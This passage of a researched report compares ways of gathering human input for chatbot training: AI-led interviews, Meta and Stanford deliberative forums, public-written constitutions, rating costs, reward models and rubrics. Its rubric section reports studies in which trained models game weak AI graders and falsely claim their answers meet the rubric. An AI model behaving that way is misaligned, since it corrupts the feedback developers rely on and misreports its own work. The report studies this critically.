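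Interviews did not help the model predict how people would act in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 with the interview, 0.27 with demographic details alone, and 0.28 when guessing the average choice for everyone. When people repeated the games, their own choices differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they apply them when money is at stake. But the model predicted more self-interested and calculating behavior than people showed, so the transcripts may have contained useful information that it did not use.

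The new analysis covers the same participants, so it is not an independent replication. Several of the researchers also have a stake in companies that simulate people with AI, although they collected the data before those companies existed.

### Anthropic's interviews

Anthropic (2025) used Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about AI in their work: 1,000 from a general sample, 125 from creative occupations and 125 scientists. The participants came from crowdwork platforms, and each interview took 10 to 15 minutes. Claude drafted the questions and researchers edited them. Afterwards, an AI tool identified common themes and counted how many people had raised each one.

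In the general sample, people wanted to hand over routine work but keep the tasks that defined their profession. Sixty-nine percent mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work, which a developer would struggle to discover from ratings of answers. All 125 creative workers wanted to stay in control of what they made, yet many acknowledged that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. They may have held this value but failed to live up to it. A developer looking only at their behaviour would probably conclude that they were happy to give up control.

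People's accounts also differed from records of use. Sixty-five percent of participants described AI's main role as helping them with tasks rather than doing the tasks for them, but in a separate analysis of conversations with Claude, 47% of tasks were collaborative and 49% were automated. Anthropic suggests several explanations, including different samples, work that people do after the conversation ends and inaccurate self-reports. The figures could also differ even if everyone's account was accurate, because the first is a share of people and the others are shares of tasks.

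In a later pilot, Anthropic interviewed almost 81,000 people in 159 countries and 70 languages about how AI had affected them and what they wanted from it. The company writes that insights from its interviews "help shape how we build Claude", but does not specify whether this means changing a product, writing training data, or something else.

### How far to trust an interview

Interviewers can influence the answers they get. In the kidney study, they told participants that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Several participants then treated waiting time as important only once it fell within that range, so a different figure might have led them to a different rule. Anthropic put its hypotheses about each group into Claude's instructions, which could have led Claude to ask more about what the company expected to find.

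Survey researchers can estimate how much differences between interviewers reduce the information in a study:

effective number of interviews = actual number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of interviews each interviewer conducts, and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. If 20 interviewers each conduct 50 interviews and ρ is only 0.01, the 1,000 interviews give about as much precision as 670 independent ones.

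A single AI interviewer largely removes these differences, but it could bias every interview in the same way. Researchers can check for this by randomly assigning people to AI interviewers that use different models or instructions. Park and colleagues compared AI and human interviewers in a pilot and found their transcripts about equally useful for prediction. However, the pilot had only 35 interviews, ten of them by humans. People could also have told the two kinds of interviewer different things, even if the transcripts were equally useful.

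People may also give the answers they think are acceptable rather than say what they believe. Almost everyone in the kidney study volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not affect who gets a kidney. Most of them probably meant it, but anyone who disagreed had a good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic's participants were talking to Claude on Anthropic's website, so they may have been more polite about AI than they would have been with a colleague.

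Sincere people can invent reasons too. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Most of the time they didn't notice the switch, and they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. The best way to check a reason is to change the fact it refers to. If the tenant says she picked a letter because it set a deadline, the researcher can remove the deadline from that letter, add one to the other and ask her to choose again.

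Somebody also has to turn the transcripts into data. Two of the kidney researchers coded the interviews separately and discussed their differences. This is a sensible way to find themes, but it doesn't show whether another team would find the same ones. In a very large study, coding errors can matter far more than sampling error. Suppose 20% of 81,000 people raise a concern, and an AI coder catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The reported share will be

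0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%.

The margin of sampling error would be only about 0.3 percentage points, so the result would look precise even though it was six points too high. Human coders could check a random sample of transcripts to estimate this bias and correct for it.

These studies interviewed each person only once, which is an even larger gap in the evidence. A participant who produced a values card about religious faith might have produced one about family a week later or with a different interviewer. Park and colleagues' participants gave the same survey answers 79.5% of the time two weeks after their interviews, but there is no equivalent figure for what they said in the interviews.

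## Deliberative panels

Participants in a deliberative panel hear from people who disagree with them before giving their views. A tenant who wants a chatbot to write the most threatening letter the law allows would have to answer a landlord who has received such letters, whereas in an interview she could just explain her reasons. Panels are therefore best suited to rules that affect many people, such as how far a chatbot should take a user's side.

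### How a Deliberative Poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll in the 1980s, and his Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has since run more than 150. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe its goal as finding out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. The online version works like this:

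1. A polling company recruits a sample meant to represent the population and surveys it on a list of proposals, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks the materials for balance.
3. Participants join random groups of about 5 to 12 people on video. Software runs the queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts quiet people and intervenes if someone is uncivil.
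4. Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of experts with competing views answers them in front of everyone.
5. Participants take the survey again.
6. A control group takes both surveys but gets no briefing materials and joins no discussions.

The control group matters because people's answers also change for other reasons, such as news stories or having thought about the first survey. The estimated effect is

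net effect = participants' average change − control group's average change.

In the American part of a 2023 forum, participants' support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points. Support in the control group fell by 0.37 points, so more than a third of the participants' change would probably have happened without any discussion. The net effect was −0.60 points.

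The main argument for deliberation is that many survey answers are non-attitudes, meaning they don't reflect a real opinion, and people who have studied a question are more likely to have one. At the 2023 forum, the share of German participants who answered "don't know" about whether chatbots made for amusement should be edgy and unpredictable fell from 19.2% to 5.3%. Participants also learned some facts, and their opinions were more considered than most survey answers, but many still didn't understand the technology. After a weekend of discussion, fewer than half in every country could pick out an accurate definition of how chatbots work, although the share of Americans who could rose from 29.5% to 37.3%.

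### Meta's forum on chatbots

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 forum, which Stanford ran with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, discussed what principles should guide how generative AI deals with its users. Another 1,108 people formed the control groups. Participants in each country held separate discussions of the same 38 proposals.

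The table gives the largest net effect in each country, in points on the scale from 0 to 10:

| Country | Proposal | Participants | Control group | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations without informing the user | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
| Spain | Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
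| United States | Use past conversations without informing the user | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

More than half of the German effect comes from a fall in the control group, which held no discussions. The fall may have been due to chance or events in Germany, but it makes the forum look more influential than the change among participants suggests.

Most opinions barely changed. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of the four countries. Of these 144 comparisons, 30 were statistically significant, and about seven would be expected by chance. Spain had eleven significant effects and the United States only four. Chang and colleagues argue that an opinion that stays the same after a weekend of counterarguments is also a finding. This is reasonable, although a developer could have learned the same opinion from an ordinary survey.

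Participants in all four countries mainly wanted users to know what a chatbot was doing and to have some control over it. After deliberating, 78% to 88% of participants, depending on the country, supported the use of past conversations if users were informed and could delete them, compared with 25% to 38% if users were not informed. Preference ratings would not easily reveal this, because a rater may score a well-personalised answer highly without knowing, or thinking to ask, how the chatbot learned so much about her.

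Deliberation also seems to have made some people more aware of trade-offs between safeguards and convenience. Before the forum, the most popular option among Americans was for a chatbot to remind users that it is a bot every time it answers. Support for this fell from 33.6% to 19%, while support for occasional reminders rose from 27.2% to 37%.

### Later forums and what companies did

In October 2024, participants in Meta and Stanford's third forum discussed how AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, should personalise what they do and interact with people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that opposition to glasses that decide for themselves what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, and support for letting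 workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. These figures don't subtract any change in the control group, so the net effects could be smaller.

The Industry-Wide Forum, also in November 2025, had more companies behind it: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part. They discussed how people should use AI agents and where agents are most valuable. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to get approval before finalising anything. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking about it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they preferred being asked to having an agent guess from their location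 or language.

Neither summary gives the size of any shift or a comparison with a control group, so it is hard to tell how much the discussions contributed.

Companies have published and praised the results more readily than they have explained how they used them. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, wrote that Meta was releasing the 2023 results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Meta's account of the Industry-Wide Forum names no product that changed. Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities, but a company might say this whether or not it had learned anything. A forum could still have influenced decisions inside these companies, but outsiders can't check this unless a company publishes which recommendations it accepted or rejected, and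 why.

Stanford announced a successor for 2026 with more companies and a broader agenda. Readers would learn much more from it than from the public summaries of the first if Stanford published the shifts in opinion, the control-group results and the companies' responses.

### Objections to deliberation

#### Organisers influence the answers

Someone has to choose the proposals, write the briefing materials and invite the experts. An advisory committee can remove obvious bias from these choices but can't make them neutral. Many of Meta's proposals came in pairs, one in which the chatbot informs the user and one in which it doesn't. This wording makes disclosure the obvious difference between them, and disclosure became one of the main findings.

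The wording of questions still mattered after people had deliberated. In Brazil, 78.2% of participants agreed that developers should train chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, with no romance. But 63.7% agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots in any way they like within the law, so at least 41.9% agreed with both. Some may have meant that chatbots should avoid romance by default but that adults should be able to override this. Others may have agreed with whichever principle they were presented with. A developer that had asked only one of these questions could have claimed public support for the policy it asked about.

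The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 1.1 to 11.8 percentage points in all ten national samples across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 forums. They may have become more positive because they learned what AI can do, or because they spent a weekend on materials prepared for an event that an AI company had sponsored. Stanford could test this by giving randomly assigned groups briefing materials from different organisations, including critics of the industry.

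#### The people who turn up are unusual

The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,344 people for the 2023 forum. Of these, 5,476 were interested in taking part, 3,974 were invited and 1,545 finished, or about 9% of those surveyed. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, sex and education, and concluded that the results apply to each country's population.

That conclusion is too strong, because weighting can correct for having too many graduates but not for having too many people who like discussing AI. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. In a Pew Research Center survey in July 2023, 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT.

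The control group came from the same pool of interested people, which makes the comparison fairer. But 74% of the controls completed the second survey, while 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, so the two groups may have differed in commitment or free time. In Germany, they differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the discussions began.

#### Groups put pressure on their members

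People in a discussion may change their minds because of a good argument or because they don't want to be the odd one out. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked for signs of this by checking whether people's opinions changed order. If everyone moves two points towards the most popular view, the person who was most opposed is still the most opposed. If some sceptics become supporters and some supporters develop doubts, the order changes. Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation,

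τ = (pairs of people in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

Suppose three people score a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If they later score it 4, 7 and 10, all three pairs keep their order and τ is 1. If instead the first person changes to 9 and the others keep their scores, two of the three pairs reverse and τ is −1/3.

The ranking of participants by opinion changed more than the control group's on 97% of questions in Meta's 2022 forum on virtual worlds, and on 93% in the 2023 forum. The discussions therefore did more than push everyone the same way. But people in different rooms could have conformed to different local majorities, which would also change the ranking across the whole forum.

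Goyal and colleagues found some evidence of group influence in a third event, in which 617 people discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 groups. The more support a group's members voiced for a proposal, the further the group's opinion moved towards it. This link also held, though slightly less strongly, among members who hadn't spoken on that proposal. It was stronger when speakers gave reasons and examples, which suggests that people were responding at least partly to arguments. However, the event had no control group, and people who give good reasons may also be more likeable or confident.

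Group influence also reduces the amount of independent evidence. Chang and colleagues used t-tests, which treat each person's change as unrelated to everyone else's. The correction for interviewers also applies to discussion groups. If 393 Americans talk in groups of ten, and differences between groups account for 5% of the variation in their changes, the forum's estimates are about as precise as those from 393 / (1 + 9 × 0.05) = 271 independent people. Some of the weaker effects might then no longer be statistically significant.

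#### The shifts may not last

Meta's 2023 forum surveyed people before and after the event, so its results can't show what they thought a month later. Someone who has just spent a weekend hearing about consent may temporarily give it more weight.

Public opinion can also change after a forum ends. In 2023, the share of American participants who said AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% before deliberation to 54.4% afterwards. In a new American sample two years later, it rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. The share before deliberation had fallen by 11.6 percentage points between the two samples, more than twice the change that deliberation produced in 2023. Developers would need to repeat panels on fast-moving subjects even if each participant's considered opinion stayed the same.

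### Whether two panels would agree

To test repeatability directly, researchers would draw two random samples from one country, give them the same materials and keep them apart. Of the AI forums, the 2023 one comes closest, because four separate national samples discussed the same proposals.

Across the 36 proposals, the net effects in any two countries correlate at 0.32 on average, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.57. These correlations are low partly because the effects were small and the measurements noisy. An effect generally had to exceed about 0.45 points to be significant, which suggests that random error accounts for around half the variation between proposals. Even if deliberation had identical effects in every country, the correlations would probably average only about 0.5. The results suggest that panels move people in partly similar directions, but one panel of this size does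 not reliably show how deliberation changes opinion on a particular proposal.

Two proposals had significant net effects in opposite directions in different countries. Support for using international perspectives that conflict with local ones fell among Brazilians and rose among Spaniards. Brazilians also became less supportive of letting people use chatbots secretly in their relationships with others, whereas the net effect in Germany was positive. The German effect was positive because support fell by 0.57 in the control group but by only 0.12 among the participants.

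Differences between countries may also be real. Support for human-like chatbots rose from 37.7% to 53.7% in Spain and fell from 41.9% to 39.6% in Germany. Participants in the two countries could have heard the same arguments and reasonably drawn different conclusions.

Two panels would agree more closely on participants' final opinions than on how those opinions changed. Participants' average score moved by at most about one point on any proposal, so panels that started with similar opinions would usually finish with similar ones. A developer that wants to know what the public thinks can therefore trust a panel's final scores more than the changes it measures. But if opinions move so little, a good ordinary survey will often be nearly as informative.

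### From public votes to a trained model

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write rules for a chatbot and then trained a model on those rules. They published the work in 2024 as *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

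The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, then looked for ones with support across different groups. Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote. Apart from a small adjustment for statements with few votes, it measures consensus by multiplying the agreement rates:

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300. If 80% of A and 30% of B agree with a statement, 65% of everyone agrees, but its consensus score is 0.24. A statement that 60% of each group supports scores 0.36, so it ranks higher despite less overall support. This scoring method protects minorities from a large majority, but it also tends to leave out the subjects on which people disagree most, where a developer most needs guidance.

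The team reworded the chosen statements as instructions that a model could apply to a pair of answers, such as choosing the one with more balanced information. A language model used these instructions to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and then to supply feedback for training. The team trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's constitution. About half of the ideas in the two sets of instructions overlapped.

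The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, including age, disability and religion. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. On contentious topics, the public's model was more likely to reframe the question positively, while the other tended to refuse.

These results show that a developer can train on public input without making a model noticeably less capable. The stereotype and mathematics tests don't measure whether the participants got what they wanted. The equal ratings could mean that the differences between the constitutions didn't matter much to users, or that ratings of individual answers couldn't detect them.

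Voting on statements requires much less of participants than deliberation does. A person can agree in two seconds that "the AI should be impartial" without considering whether a chatbot should be impartial about vaccines. Voters receive no briefing materials, and they can't question experts or reply to people who voted the other way. They can learn a little by reading other people's statements, but nobody has to give a reason for a vote. The votes are closer to stated priorities than to the conclusions of a deliberative panel, with the advantage that the public writes many of the statements.

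### AI as mediator, discussion partner and delegate

Software manages the queue in Stanford's discussions, and some researchers have given AI a larger role. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described in *Science* in 2024, writes statements intended to win a group's support. Each member writes an opinion privately. A language model drafts possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predictions to choose a statement. Members then criticise the statement, and the language model revises it.

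Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, so the study doesn't show that AI is better than a professional mediator. The system uses preference ratings to predict which statement a group will like, so it could favour vague or flattering wording for the same reasons that chatbots do. A statement that everyone can accept may also be wrong.

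Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a conversation with a chatbot changes people's opinions in the same direction as deliberation does. They recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 proposals from four earlier Deliberative Polls, about half of them from Meta's 2023 forum and the rest on subjects such as taxes, voting and energy. Three-quarters of participants discussed their assigned topic for about ten minutes with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The others talked to a chatbot about travel.

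Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the earlier polls, for both the AI proposals (p = 0.01) and the other proposals (p = 0.02). People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the pattern came from discussing the subject rather than from using a chatbot. But the American part of Meta's forum produced only four significant net effects, so it is a noisy standard for judging any particular opinion change.

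Deliberation in the original polls had reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was 0.03 points wider, a change well within chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than a room of political opponents would. They advise against training models to match the results of Deliberative Polls, because a chatbot could lead people to the same opinions by worse means, or could sometimes inform them better than the poll did.

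Participants gave the six models quite different ratings for how accurate, compelling and enjoyable they were, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of these measures. Yet the models had similar effects on participants' opinions, so a developer comparing the ratings would have learned little about which model influenced its users' beliefs more.

Deliberation takes up people's time, even with an AI mediator. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, propose that AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this idea with 746 people. Participants preferred being represented by an agent to giving their input to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between giving input to a single model and taking part directly, and 82% of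 the gap in perceived fairness.

Satisfaction with an agent doesn't show that it represented someone accurately. The agents moved policies towards the preferences of the people they represented, but had more influence when told to be more verbose or less cooperative. Someone who knew this could gain more say over a policy than someone who only told their agent what they thought.

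## What each kind of evidence costs and how it enters training

Much of the case for preference ratings is practical, because a developer can't ask a deliberative panel to judge every answer or wait a month to see how each one affects users.

### The practical case for ratings

Raters judge actual answers, such as the letter the tenant would have received. When someone instead says she values accuracy, the developer still has to work out what an accurate letter looks like. The question "which is better?" also works for almost any subject, from poems to tax advice, so a developer doesn't have to design a new test for each one.

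People can also produce ratings quickly. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build better reward models, fewer than 20 trained raters produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each. Comparisons are already in the form that a reward model learns from, whereas somebody has to decide what an interview transcript implies for the chatbot's next answer.

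The classic evidence for ratings comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. In 73% of comparisons, contractors preferred a version trained on both sample answers and ratings to one trained only to imitate the sample answers, so the ratings added something that the examples had not. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when it was supposed to rely on a supplied text (21% compared with 41%). Its training took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

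Training on ratings did not improve every behavior. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but it produced more than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxicity, and it did no better on tests of social bias. Raters can also judge an answer's text much better than its later effects. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful because this required too much speculation about how people would use it.

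Since 2022, AI models have taken over part of the raters' job. Like human raters, they can compare actual answers on any subject, and their choices can be used in training just as directly. They also respond in seconds. Human ratings are therefore no longer the only practical option, and a developer has to decide whether they are worth the extra money.

### What $75,000 buys

The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour for a half-hour task with up to 15 comparisons. Each rating therefore cost at least

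$7 / 15 = $0.47.

The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants and 21 sessions. If each session took 7.5 minutes, the middle of the planned range for a conversation, the same wage gives

2,028 × 21 × 7.5 minutes = 5,324 hours

5,324 × $14 = about $75,000.

A developer could buy about 160,000 ratings for $75,000. The trial compared five versions of one model, with about 400 people using each. A developer that only wanted to know which of two versions people preferred would need about 780 independent ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 split. Those ratings would cost about $370, so $75,000 would pay for around 200 such tests.

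Wellbeing trials need many more people because the differences they try to detect are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations (SD), a trial needs about 1,570 people per group (15.7 / 0.1²). At $37 per person for the month, two groups would cost about $115,000 and five would cost about $290,000.

Adjusting for people's starting scores can reduce these numbers a lot. Kirk and colleagues did this, which roughly halved the width of their confidence interval for emotional health, to ±0.05 SD. Quadrupling the number of people would have had the same effect, so a similar trial could detect 0.1 SD with roughly 400 people per group, or about $29,000 for two groups. The saving would probably be smaller in a longer trial, because starting scores predict later ones less well over time.

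These sums cover only participants' time. Kirk and colleagues actually paid £12 an hour plus bonuses, and their participants also filled in questionnaires. The full cost of a trial also includes recruitment, running the chatbots, ethical review and the researchers' pay.

The cost given for ratings excludes writing the prompts, generating the answers, training the raters and checking their work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 ratings, which raises the cost of each usable rating to 55 cents. Having five people rate each pair would cost $2.33 a pair before discards. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

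Published estimates of the price per comparison vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates 10 to 70 cents, while Lambert gives $1 or more, and over $10 for some prompts. A budget of $75,000 would buy 750,000 comparisons at 10 cents each but only 7,500 at $10. The estimates probably include different expenses, and judging legal advice takes longer than judging a joke.

Buying ratings also takes longer than making them. Lambert describes a small contract with a data company that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The developer often discards much of the early data while the two sides work out the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

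### What interviews and panels cost

When an AI conducts the interviews, paying participants costs little. At $14 an hour, a 15-minute interview costs $3.50, and a two-hour interview like those Park and colleagues conducted costs $28. A thousand of the longer interviews would cost $28,000. Human interviewers cost much more. If a researcher earning $50 an hour spends eight hours arranging, conducting and analysing each interview, 20 interviews will cost $8,000 in staff time alone.

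Most published prices for panels are for citizens' assemblies, which are usually longer than Deliberative Polls and end with joint recommendations. The British charity Involve's *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?* puts the cost at £150,000 to £750,000 for 50 to 250 people. For a local assembly of about 50 people meeting for 32 hours, Involve's *Frequently asked questions* puts the cost of recruiting and rewarding participants at £20,000 to £30,000, or £400 to £600 each.

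American examples fall in a similar range. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* reports that an assembly in Petaluma, California, ran for five weekends and cost $450,000. Fort Collins, Colorado, budgeted $150,000 for one, but donations and volunteered staff time brought its total value close to $500,000. DemocracyNext's *before the assembly* reports that costs elsewhere vary more widely, from $26,000 for a small assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

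In a study for the OECD, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that panels averaged 3.7 full days of meetings spread over 6.6 weeks. Among panels with known preparation times, about half needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting. A developer could therefore wait more than four months for an answer.

A one-weekend online Deliberative Poll should be faster and cheaper per person. If 500 people each spent ten hours on reading, discussion and surveys, their time would cost $70,000 at $14 an hour. Organising it would cost extra, and the result would cover only a few dozen proposals.

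### From comparisons to a reward model

When a developer trains on comparisons, people judge the first answers and a reward model scores all the later ones. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on some contractors' ratings and using them to predict other contractors' choices. The models predicted those choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose ratings they had trained on. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward models did nearly as well as another contractor would have.

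That accuracy applies to answers like those the raters saw, so developers collect new ratings as the chatbot changes. Meta collected data in 14 stages for Llama 2, according to Lambert.

Comparisons also lose the rater's reasons, so a reward model may learn that she likes firm language when what she wanted was a deadline.

### From criteria to rubric scores

Rubrics keep some of the reasons as written criteria, but during training an AI grader usually decides whether each answer meets them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions with known answers did better than using either alone.

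Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested several versions of this approach on a small model. They scored the results on HealthBench, a test that marks medical answers against rubrics written by doctors. Some of the methods used a reference answer, an example of a good answer from an expert or a stronger AI:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's overall score | 23.9% |
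| AI judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

When the AI had a reference answer, it wrote rubrics that were about as useful for training as those written by people. Without one, its rubrics did barely better than a simple overall score that used a reference answer. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the knowledge in the reference answer. Experts can supply that knowledge for a medical question, but no reference answer can settle how blunt a chatbot should be with a tenant who has made a mistake.

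Rubrics can fail when the AI grader makes mistakes, because training seeks those mistakes out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI grader. Three leading models then regraded the answers. The researchers counted how much of the credit newly gained between checks went to criteria that all three rejected:

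| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader agreed with the majority of the three models on 83% of medical criteria and wrongly gave credit on only about 10%. An error rate that looks tolerable in a test can therefore become a serious problem once a model trains against the grader.

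The most common mistake was giving full credit to a response that met only half of a two-part requirement. Suppose the tenant's rubric requires a letter that cites the right law and explains how it applies. A weak grader may accept a letter that only cites the law, and the chatbot will learn to leave out the explanation.

A chatbot can also learn to influence the grader. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the explanation the user had asked for. Late in training, on 41.2% of prompts, all eight of its answers received full marks, so the rubric could no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones. Developers can watch for such problems by having a stronger model from another family regrade the answers during training, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026).

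Better grading does not help when the rubric leaves something out. Even with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that AI judges who used the rubric favoured the trained model, while judges without it favoured the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A letter to the landlord could earn every point for law, deadline and tone while including three irrelevant threats, because the rubric had no criterion against them.

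All of these judges were AI models, so the study doesn't show which answers people would have preferred. But it shows why high rubric scores are weak evidence of a better chatbot when developers train and test with the same kind of rubric. Gunjal and colleagues also found improvements on a multiple-choice science test, which is harder to game this way.

### From principles to AI feedback

Principles are more general than rubrics, so a model has to do more of the interpretation. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model takes the place of human raters, revising and comparing answers according to the principles.

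People write the principles, but they don't have to see any of the answers. Under a principle such as "be honest without being unkind", the model determines how gently to tell the tenant that her case is weak. A deliberative panel's conclusions would probably enter training this way, as public votes did in Collective Constitutional AI, and panel members could approve the wording without knowing how a model will apply it.

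Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings have high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Human raters also have biases, including a shared liking for long and confident answers. But an AI judge can add biases of its own, such as favouring answers it wrote itself. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge matched users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, even though it could see the same personal details as the chatbot. It chose answers that used those details far more often than the users did.

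The researchers raised accuracy to 72.8% by combining the two sources. A language model proposed criteria to explain users' choices and scored the answers on them, and the researchers then used 291 clear preferences to learn how much weight to give each criterion. Even a small number of human ratings may therefore correct some of an AI judge's bias. At 47 cents each, 291 ratings would cost about $136, although the team had to collect more than 1,000 to get that many clear preferences.

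AI feedback looks much better when judged by cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on either human or AI preference data and compared the results at equal budgets. They priced a human comparison at $1.30 and an AI one at about a cent for general helpfulness, including the cost of generating the conversation, so $1,000 bought 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI ones.

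Human data never beat AI data at equal cost. On helpfulness, AI data produced most of its benefit within a few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Results from human data kept improving with more spending, and at $13,000 they passed the best result from AI data for two of the three models. On summaries of Reddit posts, human data still trailed AI data for all three models at that budget.

The comparison may favour AI data, because an AI judge also scored the final models. If that judge shares a bias with the AI that labelled the training data, the bias will raise the scores of models trained on those labels even if their answers are no better. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 helpfulness comparisons. They agreed with it 72% and 76% of the time, and with each other 80% of the time. This suggests that the judge makes few obvious errors, but it doesn't show that users would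 choose the same model. The study is good evidence that AI feedback can cheaply produce answers that an AI judge likes, but weaker evidence that it can replace human ratings.

Banerjee and colleagues found that splitting the budget between human and AI data did no better than using the better source alone, but they didn't select which comparisons most needed a person. Lambert describes other work in which the best results came from sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to AI.

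### From trial results to a choice between models

In a wellbeing trial, participants use finished versions of a chatbot and report how they are doing. The developer keeps the version that seems best, without substituting a model's judgment for anyone's. This method loses detail. Kirk and colleagues collected ratings of more than 37,000 conversations, but measured emotional health only at the start and end of the month. If one group had finished in better health, the result could not have shown which conversations helped.

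A developer could try to recover the detail by training a model to predict later wellbeing from conversations, then using its predictions as a reward. But each person supplies only one final score for about 20 conversations. The prediction would also be another surrogate outcome, and it could stop reflecting wellbeing once a developer trained on it.

### The practical comparison

The costs below cover participants' time at $14 an hour unless the table gives another basis:

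| Evidence | Volume | Delay | Cost | Coverage | Route into training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference ratings | Thousands a week from a small team | Days to weeks | At least $0.47 each; $1 to over $10 by Lambert's estimate | Any answer a rater can judge on sight | Reward model |
| Stated priorities and criteria | Thousands of people | Days to weeks | About $1.20 for five minutes | What people know they want and can describe | Rubric scores |
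| Everyday feedback | Up to millions of signals | Almost none | Very little per signal | Real tasks, but mostly from users who respond | Reward model, or choice between models |
| Hindsight ratings | Limited by how many people return | Minutes if simulated, weeks or more if real | An extra survey, plus finding people again | Advice with an outcome the user can see | Reward model |
| Wellbeing measures | A few scores per person | Weeks or months | About $37 per person for four weeks | Effects of a whole model on its users | Choice between finished models |
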